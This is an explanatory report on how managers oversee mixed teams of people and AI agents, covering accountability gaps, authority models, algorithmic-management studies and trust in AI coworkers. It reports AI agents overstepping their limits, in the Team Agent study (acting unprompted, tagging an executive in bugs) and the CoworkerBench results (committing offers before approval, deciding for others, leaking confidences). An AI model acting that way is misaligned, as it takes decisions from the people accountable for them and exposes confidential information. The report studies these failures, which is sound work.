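# Oversight failures when managers supervise mixed teams of human and AI workers

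## What does the manager of a mixed team supervise, and what counts as a failure of oversight?

A mixed team is a group of people and AI agents whose work one manager is answerable for. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal, such as editing files or sending messages, without a person approving each step. A chatbot only returns text, and the user takes any action. Some organisations give an agent a standing role, with a name, a job description and perhaps a place on the organisational chart, which makes it an AI employee. The underlying software need not change, because the term describes the agent's position in the organisation and how much it may decide there.

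Overseeing a mixed team means setting the work, monitoring it, correcting or stopping it, and answering for the result. Managers have always done this for human workers. When AI agents join the team, these four responsibilities can easily be split among different people, and a manager's signature no longer reliably shows who controlled the work.

### A finance team with an invoice agent

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary mid-sized firm whose finance department treats an AI agent called Heath Ledger as an employee, with a job title, a place on the team's workflow chart and a monthly performance review. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, and looks for the matching purchase order. It then drafts a short memo on any discrepancy (a missing order number, a price that does not match, an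 odd quantity) and recommends that the firm approve, reject or hold the invoice. It may send the packet to the budget owner, ask for missing documents and put the invoice into the next payment run on its own. It may not release money, and a human manager signs before any payment leaves. If two human clerks worked alongside the agent, handling disputed bills and new suppliers, the manager would be supervising a mixed team.

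Real deployments resemble this. A senior executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues about an agent that had a job description and performance targets and was "treated as a team member". The bank BNY launched its first "digital employee" in 2025. Its chief information officer, quoted in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), insists that accountability stays with the bank's people. Fuller (2026) supports the practice in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, arguing that employee-like roles with clear boundaries and regular evaluation help leaders decide which work belongs to people and which to machines.

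In the finance team, the manager sets the work by deciding which invoices go to the agent, how large a price difference it may let through and which steps it may take alone. These decisions depend heavily on how the manager thinks of the agent. Ferrazzi and Smith, who work for a consultancy, describe people treating agents as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. A manager who thinks of the agent as an intern reads every packet, perhaps wastefully, while one who thinks of it as an expert tends to defer to it. The same agent may need as much supervision as an intern on a new supplier's first invoice and very little on the monthly electricity bill.

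Watching the work means reading packets, sampling them, or looking at logs of what the agent did. In the theoretical commentary *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) give reasons why this is harder than watching older software. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, and its fluent explanations can hide weak evidence. The agent can also change when its supplier updates the model or someone alters its instructions, memory or access to tools. Human clerks don't change in a closely comparable way. After a model update, an agent's good record on invoices in February is weaker evidence about March than a clerk's would be, and the finance manager may not have heard about the update.

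The manager can correct or stop the agent's work either before it takes effect or afterward. She can refuse to sign a payment before it goes out, but the agent has finished routing and scheduling by the time she looks, so she can only undo what it did. To fix a recurring error, someone has to change the agent's rules or switch it off, which may take permissions that only the IT department holds.

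Someone then has to answer for the result, which an AI agent cannot do. It can produce an explanation of an overpayment when asked, but the firm cannot dock its pay or dismiss it in any way that matters to it.

### Trust, reliance and the words for responsibility

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a human or AI worker's output without checking it. They often diverge. A manager with two hundred packets to clear by Friday may rely on an agent she does not trust, and another may trust the agent completely but still check every packet because the auditors require it. Whether a bad invoice gets paid depends only on reliance, so a survey of how much managers trust AI is weaker evidence about oversight than it seems. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the worker is on the task. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of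 checking it oneself, is one well-known way to lose that calibration.

Accountability, blame and liability are also distinct, and one person can bear all three or only one. Suppose the firm pays a bill twice. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, as when the finance director asks the manager to explain the error. Blame is a judgement of fault, such as the clerks' private view that a colleague was careless. Liability means that a court can make someone pay compensation or punish them.

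When an AI employee makes a mistake, people may feel that the AI is responsible, even though an organisation can hold only humans to account. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when the AI errs, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." The researchers call this mismatch an accountability wedge.

### How a manager keeps the signature and loses control

Economists described the underlying problem long before teams included AI workers. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to approve what he proposes.

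In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what each is worth with probability E, which she raises by spending effort, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the best project for herself. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. Write B for the value to her of the right choice, α for the share of it she can expect from his favourite (in the simplest case, the chance that they favour the same project), and g(E) for the cost of her effort. Her expected payoff is then

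EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

and she investigates up to the point where (1 − αe)B = g′(E). The left side is what a little more checking is worth to her. It shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more often right.

If the invoice agent takes the subordinate's place, e is close to 1 because the agent nearly always delivers a recommendation, and α becomes the chance that the recommendation is the one the manager would have reached with all the facts. If, for illustration, B is 1 and the cost of checking is E²/2, the best E is 1 − α. When the agent is right 60% of the time, the manager properly checks 40% of invoices, and wrong recommendations get past her on 24% of all invoices. When the agent is right 95% of the time, she checks 5%, and wrong recommendations get past her on just under 5%. The firm makes far fewer mistakes with the more accurate agent, but the manager's detection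 rate, the share of errors she finds, drops from 40% to 5%, and the agent settles 95% of the invoices she signs.

The manager need not be lazy to behave this way. She is responding sensibly to a better agent, and if one invoice could ruin the firm, B for that invoice is large and by the same calculation she should read it. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberately leaving small matters to a subordinate, which can be good management. The firm should worry when a manager has slid into rubber-stamping large matters without anyone deciding that she should. The causes they list would fit a busy finance office: too many subordinates for one superior, decisions too urgent to investigate, and authority split among several bosses. They note that outside examiners who first see a thesis when it arrives for examination usually have to accept it.

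The theory fits AI imperfectly in one respect. For Aghion and Tirole, a superior's loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to get his way puts more effort into finding good projects. They show that a firm does best to overload its superiors somewhat, because this makes its promise not to interfere credible. But an AI invoice agent does not work harder when its manager is too busy to overrule it. The firm saves the manager's time, but it does not get the extra initiative it would get from a person.

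### Four arrangements

Heath Ledger represents the simplest arrangement, in which the manager directs an agent. She is responsible, at least formally, for all four acts of oversight, and she can judge a packet only after the agent finishes it.

In a second arrangement, the manager directs a person who runs agents. A clerk might have three agents chasing suppliers and reconciling accounts. The clerk sets and watches their work, and the manager sees what the clerk passes up, possibly without knowing which parts a person wrote. Agents two levels below the manager can then have the real authority over work the manager signs. One large consulting firm is deliberately creating this arrangement in a field experiment that Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered as *Creating AI Coworkers*. The firm's employees build agents and train them on their own knowledge, and a random half get credit for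 the agents through recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities.

Several people may also share one agent. Finance, purchasing and the budget owners might all depend on Heath Ledger, with IT maintaining it. Aghion and Tirole find that when several superiors split the benefit of good decisions, each has less reason to investigate and may leave it to the others. But if each person can do a little checking easily but a lot only with great effort, having more checkers improves coverage. Which effect occurs in a given office depends on whether anyone has divided up the checking. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) raises the practical questions of who reviews an agent's performance and who has the authority to change the workflow it runs.

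Finally, software may do part of the managing, such as allocating invoices between clerks and agents or scoring the clerks' speed. This is called algorithmic management. The human manager then supervises a team whose daily instructions she did not write.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" by features such as who leads and how much members depend on one another. They found five quite different kinds of team, and they doubt that findings transfer freely between them.

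### How common AI employees are

The most direct figures come from Wiles and colleagues, who surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leadership presents AI as employees or teammates, and 23% said AI agents appear on its organisational or workflow charts. The practice was most common in large firms and in technology and financial services. (The paper dates the survey to January 2025, but Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the study for January 2026, so the printed year looks like a slip.)

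The 23% is a share of managers in two professions, recruited through a commercial expert network, not a share of companies. A workflow chart also commits a firm to less than an organisational chart does. Three of the four authors work at the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Still, many more leaders see AI as a coworker than have redrawn a chart. In a survey published by BCG (2025), 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool.

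Broader and newer surveys, which cover agents at work with or without a formal role, show that agents are spreading quickly, but mainly in large companies. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 employees, managers and leaders in more than a dozen markets. Among regular AI users, 30% said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13% a year earlier, and another 50% reported experiments or pilots. The 30% figure excludes people who seldom use AI, which probably raises it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in some part of the business, up from 27%. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

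Supervision is also changing. In the BCG survey, 47% said their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI, and 52% said they spent more time reviewing and correcting its output. 55% of managers said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI, compared with 41% of leaders, who are the most likely to have written such guidance.

### Four kinds of failure

A manager who samples sensibly will let some errors through to the bank, so one such error does not by itself show that oversight failed. Failures of oversight are more specific, and one mistake can illustrate them all. A supplier sends the same bill twice, the second time under a new invoice number. The agent matches both invoices to the same purchase order and recommends paying both, and the firm does.

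Perhaps the manager signed without opening the packet because the agent had been right for months. But it had been right about ordinary invoices, and nobody had tested it on duplicates. Her trust was misplaced because she relied on the agent more than its reliability on this task justified. A manager who redoes every packet by hand trusts the agent too little, and loses hours she could have spent on the clerks' disputed bills.

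Or she may have opened the packet to check it and still passed the duplicate. That is an error missed in checking, and telling her to trust the agent less may not help, since she was already looking. She might instead have escalated the packet to someone else for further review. Escalation helps if the second reader reads the packet. If each reader assumes the other has read it, both may sign it when neither has checked it.

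Afterwards the firm may wrongly reprimand the clerk who forwarded the packet, although he had no access to past payments and could not have seen the duplicate. Madeleine Elish calls a person in his position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system over which he had little control. Blaming the AI agent is no better, because it changes nothing for the people who configured it.

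The remaining failure is that nobody is answerable. Suppose IT wrote the matching rule, an outside supplier updated the model, the finance director approved the deployment, and the manager approved a duplicate payment on a screen that did not show earlier payments. Each can truthfully say that catching the duplicate was someone else's job. An accountability gap exists when a mistake has happened and no person both had the power to prevent it and must answer for it. Punishing the clerk does not close the gap, because he could not have prevented the mistake.

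A survey of 775 leaders by The Conference Board, a business research group, suggests that the conditions for such gaps exist. In the survey, which Sugue (2026) reports in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, 37% of leaders called the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear. At organisations with highly integrated AI, 85% of respondents reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% at those still exploring AI. Experience with AI may lead organisations to clarify ownership, or organisations with clear ownership may adopt AI faster. The 85% would also include any organisation whose named owner cannot view the agent's past payments or switch it off.

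## What do studies of algorithmic management show about managers who share authority with software?

Firms handed parts of the manager's job to software well before they gave AI agents job titles. Algorithmic management therefore provides the longest record of how managers act when they have formal authority but software shapes their decisions.

### Instructing, monitoring and evaluating

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts the software by three functions. The adoption figures below come from its survey of employers.

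| Function | Examples | Firms using it, average of four European countries | Firms using it, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Allocating shifts and tasks, assigning clients | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | Tracking hours, speed, location or the tone of calls | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating | Setting targets, rewarding or sanctioning performance | 35% | 11% |

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research from several disciplines on how such software changes employers' control over workers. In their account, employers use algorithms to direct workers (by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending actions), to evaluate them (by recording and rating) and to discipline them (by replacing and rewarding). Compared with other means of control, such as assembly lines and rulebooks, algorithms draw on more kinds of data, respond immediately, adjust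 to what people do and are harder to understand. They are harder to understand because employers often keep them secret, few workers have the training to read them, and even specialists can struggle to understand machine-learning models.

Software recommendations can help a great deal. Crisis Text Line, which connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, found that the word "ibuprofen" predicted a need for emergency help far better than "suicide" did. Once its software moved such messages up the queue, the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. But at a telecommunications company in the same review, salespeople on commission could not see the basis for the recommendations they received, which often conflicted with their own judgement of the best customers. They pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them.

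Much of the evidence Kellogg and colleagues gathered comes from platforms such as Uber and Upwork, where a worker may never speak to a human manager, but conventional workplaces usually still have one. *Algorithmic Management*, an article in the Weizenbaum Institute's journal, follows the sociologist Alex Wood in treating most systems as "conditional", meaning they depend on input from human managers. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, found this in warehouses, where managers probe the context behind what the tracking software records. Their findings contradict some theorists' expectation that warehouse managers would lose their discretion because everyone would think the algorithm more reliable.

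### What managers told the OECD

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results of the employer survey, in which mid-level managers answered for more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to the summary in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of firms in the United States had adopted at least one of 15 tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more tools.

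The definition is very broad. It includes software that doesn't use AI and tools that only collect data about workers, so an electronic time clock would seem to qualify. Tools that sanction poor performance were much rarer, at 14% across all six countries. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often software meaningfully influences who gets hired, punished or promoted.

Sixty per cent of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, and they attributed this to more information, speed and autonomy. The survey did not measure whether the decisions had in fact improved. Among managers whose firms use the tools, the most common complaint was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, reported by 28%. The tool's logic was hard to follow for 27%, and the same share saw inadequate protection of workers' health. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard,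 such as guidelines, audits or an ethics officer, so some managers evidently find accountability unclear even where safeguards exist.

### What happens when managers overrule the software

A manager who overrules software has kept real authority over that decision, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied whether firms benefit when managers do this. They looked at 15 firms filling one kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their recruiters to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

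Recruiters often went against the test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided the count by the largest number possible with those applicants and vacancies. For example, if five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs and the recruiter hires one of each, she has chosen one yellow over four unhired greens, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is ten, from hiring two yellows, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

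Recruiters who overruled the hiring test more often made worse hires. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), her hires stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time. A recruiter might make an exception because she learned something in the interview that the test missed, but she might also misjudge the applicant or favour someone for reasons that don't help the firm. If recruiters had overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did it most would have made the best hires.

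Hoffman and colleagues tried to rule out innocent explanations for the exceptions. The data cover hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. But the pattern held in groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where refusals are a less likely explanation. At the six firms that supplied data on output per hour, the exceptions brought no detectable gain, which is evidence against the idea that recruiters accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. Greens whom a recruiter passed over and then hired in a later month also stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds the same recruiter had hired ahead of them.

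Still, nobody assigned discretion to recruiters at random, and the setting gave human judgement little chance to help. The job was simple and solitary, and the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own impressions to be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. Their result also compares recruiters who made many exceptions with recruiters who made fewer, so it doesn't imply that making none would be best.

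In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied merchants who could override software decisions at a seller of car parts. The overrides reduced profit overall but raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle, where one would expect merchants to know things that past sales do not yet show. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price most products and managers can intervene. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues measured those interventions in two field experiments and found that some improved commercial results while others harmed them.

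The evidence on stock ordering looks less favourable to managers. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment with an automatic ordering system, store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended one and rushed to order when it did not. A manager who knows about a street festival next week has a good reason to order early, but constantly ordering both earlier and later than recommended looks more like habit.

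Across these studies, discretion added value when the manager had recent or local knowledge that the software's data lacked. It did harm in routine decisions where the software had data on many similar cases and the manager saw little of how her own choices turned out. Managers can also prevent rare disasters, a benefit that averages miss. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe unsupervised pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny. The penny listings cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A manager whose everyday overrides lose a little money may still be worth having if she stops an error like these. A firm could restrict her everyday adjustments but let her keep the power to halt absurd decisions.

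### When the manager's interests differ from the firm's

Managers also overrule software because it threatens something they are judged on. In 2026 Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers were resisting software that recommends where to place workers. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the resistance to distrust, particularly of recommendations that seemed to threaten output in the manager's own area. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that managers asked engineers to turn off automatic functions. In internal documents, Amazon acknowledged that some sites overstaffed areas and edited time records to hide hours. Other managers argued that conditions in a warehouse change too fast for the algorithm to keep up.

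An Amazon spokesperson disputed the premise, saying that the company was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the report relied partly on an early planning document. The company said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

According to one of Amazon's internal documents, the company cannot measure how accurate its recommendations are unless managers follow them. But if Amazon forced every manager to comply, it would never find out what the managers had known. To learn both things, a firm in warehousing or elsewhere has to allow some overrides and block others, preferably at random.

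### The presumption of correctness

The override studies cover managers who felt free to disagree. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed people for whom disagreeing had a price. They spoke for about an hour and a half each with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who used AI systems at work. (Their use of "AI" includes rule-based scheduling and lending software, and "manager" in their typology means a system whose output becomes the expected course of action.)

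In the five management cases, workers described the system's output as presumed correct, so they had to justify departing from it but needed little explanation for following it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The physicians in the study, by contrast, expected to evaluate the software's suggestions and override them, because that was part of practising medicine. The presumption therefore came at least as much from how the organisation had arranged the work as from the software.

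Such a presumption can keep a manager from overriding the software even when she is right. Suppose that in some kinds of cases the software would be right 80% of the time and the manager, who knows the people involved, 95% of the time. If her colleagues blame her five times as much for a mistake made by overriding the software as for one made by following it, then over 100 such cases she would receive 20 units of blame for following it and 25 for overriding it. She therefore follows it, and the firm gets 20 errors instead of five. This differs from automation bias because she may know that the software is wrong.

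A crew member at a restaurant or retail chain would struggle to prove that a schedule is unfair, because one day's schedule is not enough evidence. One interviewee wondered why a particular colleague was "always, always at the bar" and guessed that the system favoured speed, but had no way to check. To contest the pattern, the worker would need weeks of assignments and the rules behind them. The worker had also lost touch with the human managers whom people used to ask about such things. A supply chain analyst, seeing the conflict from the other side, complained that when people ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

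Two bank branch managers were in an even more difficult position. An automated system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the refusals to customers. Both managers described bankruptcies that had followed medical bills or natural disasters, where their experience suggested that the system had missed something. The system gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the outcome. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a person remains accountable for a decision that the AI now has the authority to make. They note that Özdemir and colleagues (2026) found much the same among frontline supervisors under algorithmic management.

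Five management cases are too few to show how common the presumption is, and each role in the study came mostly from one industry, so the norms of medicine or banking might explain part of the contrast. The presumption also isn't always harmful. At the firms Hoffman and colleagues studied, requiring recruiters to justify each exception might well have improved hiring, but only if recruiters who gave a good reason could get the exception approved.

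### Does any of this carry over to AI agents?

A branch manager explaining a refused loan and a finance manager explaining an overpayment that an invoice agent recommended are both answerable for decisions they did not make. But unlike the bank's software, which tells people what to do, the invoice agent takes instructions from the finance manager.

Having AI workers on the team changes who can resist the system's instructions. The chain's crew members followed the schedule while someone was checking and then drifted back to their own habits, and salespeople complied for show. Such resistance is a nuisance for the firm, but it also alerts a manager that something may be wrong with the system. An invoice agent given a bad rule will normally keep applying it without complaint, so its manager has to find the fault by looking at the work.

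Overruling an agent also disrupts other people's work less. If the finance manager rejects a payment packet, she loses time but does not upset a colleague's shift or the next department's plan. But while a warehouse manager can walk across the floor and see what the software has missed, the finance manager often sees only the documents the agent has already read and the agent's summary of them, so she may have less private knowledge to bring to the decision. The override studies suggest that her discretion will then be less useful, except in unusual cases, such as a new supplier she has heard something about.

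The hiring and pricing results probably transfer best to AI agents, since an agent that recommends approving or rejecting an invoice plays much the same role as a test that rates an applicant green or red. But none of these studies tested agents, and a manager may find an agent's fluent written argument harder to dismiss than a colour rating. The presumption of correctness could also appear with agents if a firm makes their output the default and asks managers to explain only their disagreements. Kellogg and colleagues' findings on surveillance and lost voice concern people, so in a mixed team they would apply to the human clerks.

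*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined AI agents trained on a manager's messages and past decisions. These agents would attend meetings and handle routine business in the manager's place. The manager would direct the agent, which would in turn direct the staff. Both groups worried about who would be accountable. Because the scenarios were invented, the findings show only what participants feared and hoped for. A worker who objected to an instruction from such an agent would be contesting both the software and her own boss, who might not know the agent had given it.

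## How do managers and teams decide how far to trust an AI member?

When a clerk joins a finance team, the manager usually gives him easy work first and checks all of it. As he keeps getting it right, she checks less and gives him harder jobs, until he deals with difficult suppliers on his own. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman's 1995 paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* describes her as judging his ability, his integrity (whether he keeps to principles she accepts) and his benevolence (whether he means her well). She can't observe any of these directly, so she relies on cues such as how his early work turned out, how clearly he explains it, whether he admits mistakes, and what his last employer thought of him.

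A few months of good work on small tasks is decent evidence of how a person will handle larger ones, because human abilities tend to occur together. A clerk who can sort out a messy supplier account can almost certainly copy a date correctly, and he probably knows without being told that he shouldn't forward the salary list.

An AI agent's abilities don't go together the way a person's do, and several of the cues people use to judge a colleague lose their value. An agent can explain itself clearly whether or not it is right, and its friendliness is configured. The closest thing it has to a reference is a benchmark score, which can also mislead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

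### An agent that skipped its probation

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when working teams at a large technology company added an AI agent called Team Agent. The paper does not name the company, but all the authors work at Google and some of them built the agent.

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it the same access as a human colleague to chats, documents, code and the bug tracker. It answered requests, but it also acted unprompted, filing bugs it inferred from conversations, scheduling meetings, commenting on documents and privately messaging people about their tone. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable. Each team had its own copy, with its own memory. More than 20 teams used it over five months, producing over 41,000 conversational turns, counting both people's messages and the agent's.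 In June and July 2026, researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers. Some had used the agent for five months and others for a week.

Several participants judged the agent as they would a new recruit, and objected that it had started with the freedoms of an established team member. One said that a junior employee gets easy tasks first and more autonomy after doing them well. Another said of the agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams put the agent on probation themselves. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct it. A participant from another team suggested first seeing whether the agent does what people ask, and only then letting it act unprompted.

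These probations were less informative than they would have been with a person. One participant pointed out that the agent could be great at debugging and still get every social norm wrong, a combination seldom seen in a human colleague. It found one fault in a way that, according to another user, no human would have tried. Yet on one team it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. Qadri and colleagues think the agent mistook the executive's presence in the organisation for involvement in the work. A human engineer good enough to find obscure faults would know not to do this, but a manager who had watched only the agent's debugging would have had no warning that the agent might.

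Corrections were also hard to verify. One participant described asking the agent to respond less often. The agent agreed, but the participant could not see where, or whether, it had stored the instruction. When a person agrees to a correction, the agreement itself gives a modest reason to trust them.

Some of the variation in trust had little to do with the agent's reliability. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and one member trusted it more because of its social manner, while others found that manner fake or unsettling. People who saw the agent as their own team's experiment forgave its early failures, but a participant who felt it had been "thrust upon us" held its interruptions against it. When a manager asks the team how well the agent is doing, the answers may partly reflect how it was introduced.

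One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Each of the nine sees only part of the agent's record, so it may seem dependable to someone who asks only for meeting summaries.

Teams can also rely on an agent without deciding to trust it. One participant asked for help in the group chat, and the agent reacted to the messages. Colleagues took the reaction to mean that someone was dealing with the problem and stopped replying, although the agent was not helping. The participant called this a "bystander effect". This is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible because people in work chats use reactions to show that they have taken on a task.

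The study is good evidence that such things happen, but poor evidence of how often. Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited people with both favourable and unfavourable views, so the proportions among the 17 participants mean little. All of them worked at one company where experimenting with AI is normal, and the researchers relied on what participants recalled rather than measuring changes in behaviour. Team Agent was also built to take a lot of initiative. A more reserved agent would probably have annoyed people less, though it would also have found fewer obscure bugs.

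### Good at the job, poor at discretion

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that measures this unevenness. It gave agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with an inbox, files and usually a chat and a calendar. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played all the coworkers, each with a role and goals, and some of them pressed the agent for things it should have refused. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but the agent has to work out whose approval it needs, what it may tell a customer and when to wait. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also graded each day against a list of checks for that task, and the agent passed only if it met all of them. There were 566 checks across the 100 tasks. Eleven models attempted each task three times, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The grader was one of the eleven, but a model from another developer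 regraded 60 workdays and produced the same pass rates.

In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, updated the listings and told everyone who needed to know. In two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those two, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

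Astra passed 68% of tasks on a single attempt, 84% at least once in three attempts, and only 50% all three times. Suppose a manager tries Astra once on one of these tasks, it passes, and she stops checking its work. The chance that it also passes on the next two attempts is about 73% (50 divided by 68), so in roughly one such case in four, she would miss a failure in those two attempts.

The agents failed more often at duties involving other people than at technical ones. Averaged over the eleven models, they passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent can meet alone with what it has. They passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness, which cover keeping confidences, raising a colleague's mistake privately and not prejudging people, and 76.3% of the other checks that depend on relationships. The most common failure in discretion and fairness was giving away a secret while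 refusing to reveal it, because the agent's hedges showed what it was hiding. Agents also made decisions that belonged to someone else and promised things that nobody had agreed to.

Barres and colleagues had 54 American business and finance professionals do some of the same workdays. The table compares the shares of checks passed on tasks that were graded the same way.

| Type of check | Professionals | Average agent | Best agent |
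|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Depends on other people, discretion aside | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The test conditions favoured the agents. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time. On about two-thirds of these days they had an AI assistant, which could not open spreadsheets or documents. Working alone on a core set of eight tasks, they fully passed 6% of their days, compared with 54% for Astra. A clerk in her own office would surely do better than they did, so the table does not show that agents outperform employees.

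Comparing scores within each column is more useful. The professionals scored 13 points lower on discretion than on technical work, and the average agent scored 38 points lower. The fast clock may explain some of that difference, since it would hurt people most on technical work. Even so, excellent technical work should reassure a manager much less about an agent's discretion than about a person's. The best agent scored only 18 points lower on discretion, so the gap between the two skills may be shrinking among top agents.

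Choosing a more capable model only partly solves the problem. Across 15 models, Epoch AI's capability index correlated at 0.87 with performance on everything except keeping confidences, and at only 0.30 with keeping them. With higher reasoning effort, models omitted required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. The result on confidences is based on only 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the grader less often on these than on the others.

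The overall pass rates do not measure how often agents fail at ordinary office work either, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. The coworkers were simulated, and may be more patient than real ones. The benchmark also shows how quickly judgements about agents go out of date. Of the models Barres and colleagues tested, the best one released in April 2026 passed 20% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 68% for Astra in November. A manager who rightly decided in spring not to trust agents with this kind of work should test them again.

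### How people react when an AI makes a mistake

Managers often form their view of an agent from one memorable error. In several experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how far off it was. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost money as a result, because the model was more accurate.

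Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*, published in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a manager expects a delivery in 10 days, is advised to expect it in 20 and revises the estimate to 14, the estimate has moved 40% of the way toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.4. Participants gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result, so experienced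 managers may not be the best judges of an agent.

The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Later experiments mostly support the view that seeing errors changes how much people rely on an algorithm. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol's *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2017) did not replicate a general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people's use of the automated adviser fell significantly more than their use of the human one. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues reported that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but differently once they had seen each of them err. The effect of seeing errors disappeared if the adviser visibly improved. The evidence is mixed on how far people trust an algorithm before they see it err. Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson found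 in 2021 that people counting crowds in photographs relied more on an algorithm than on other people's estimates as the counting got harder, which fits algorithm appreciation.

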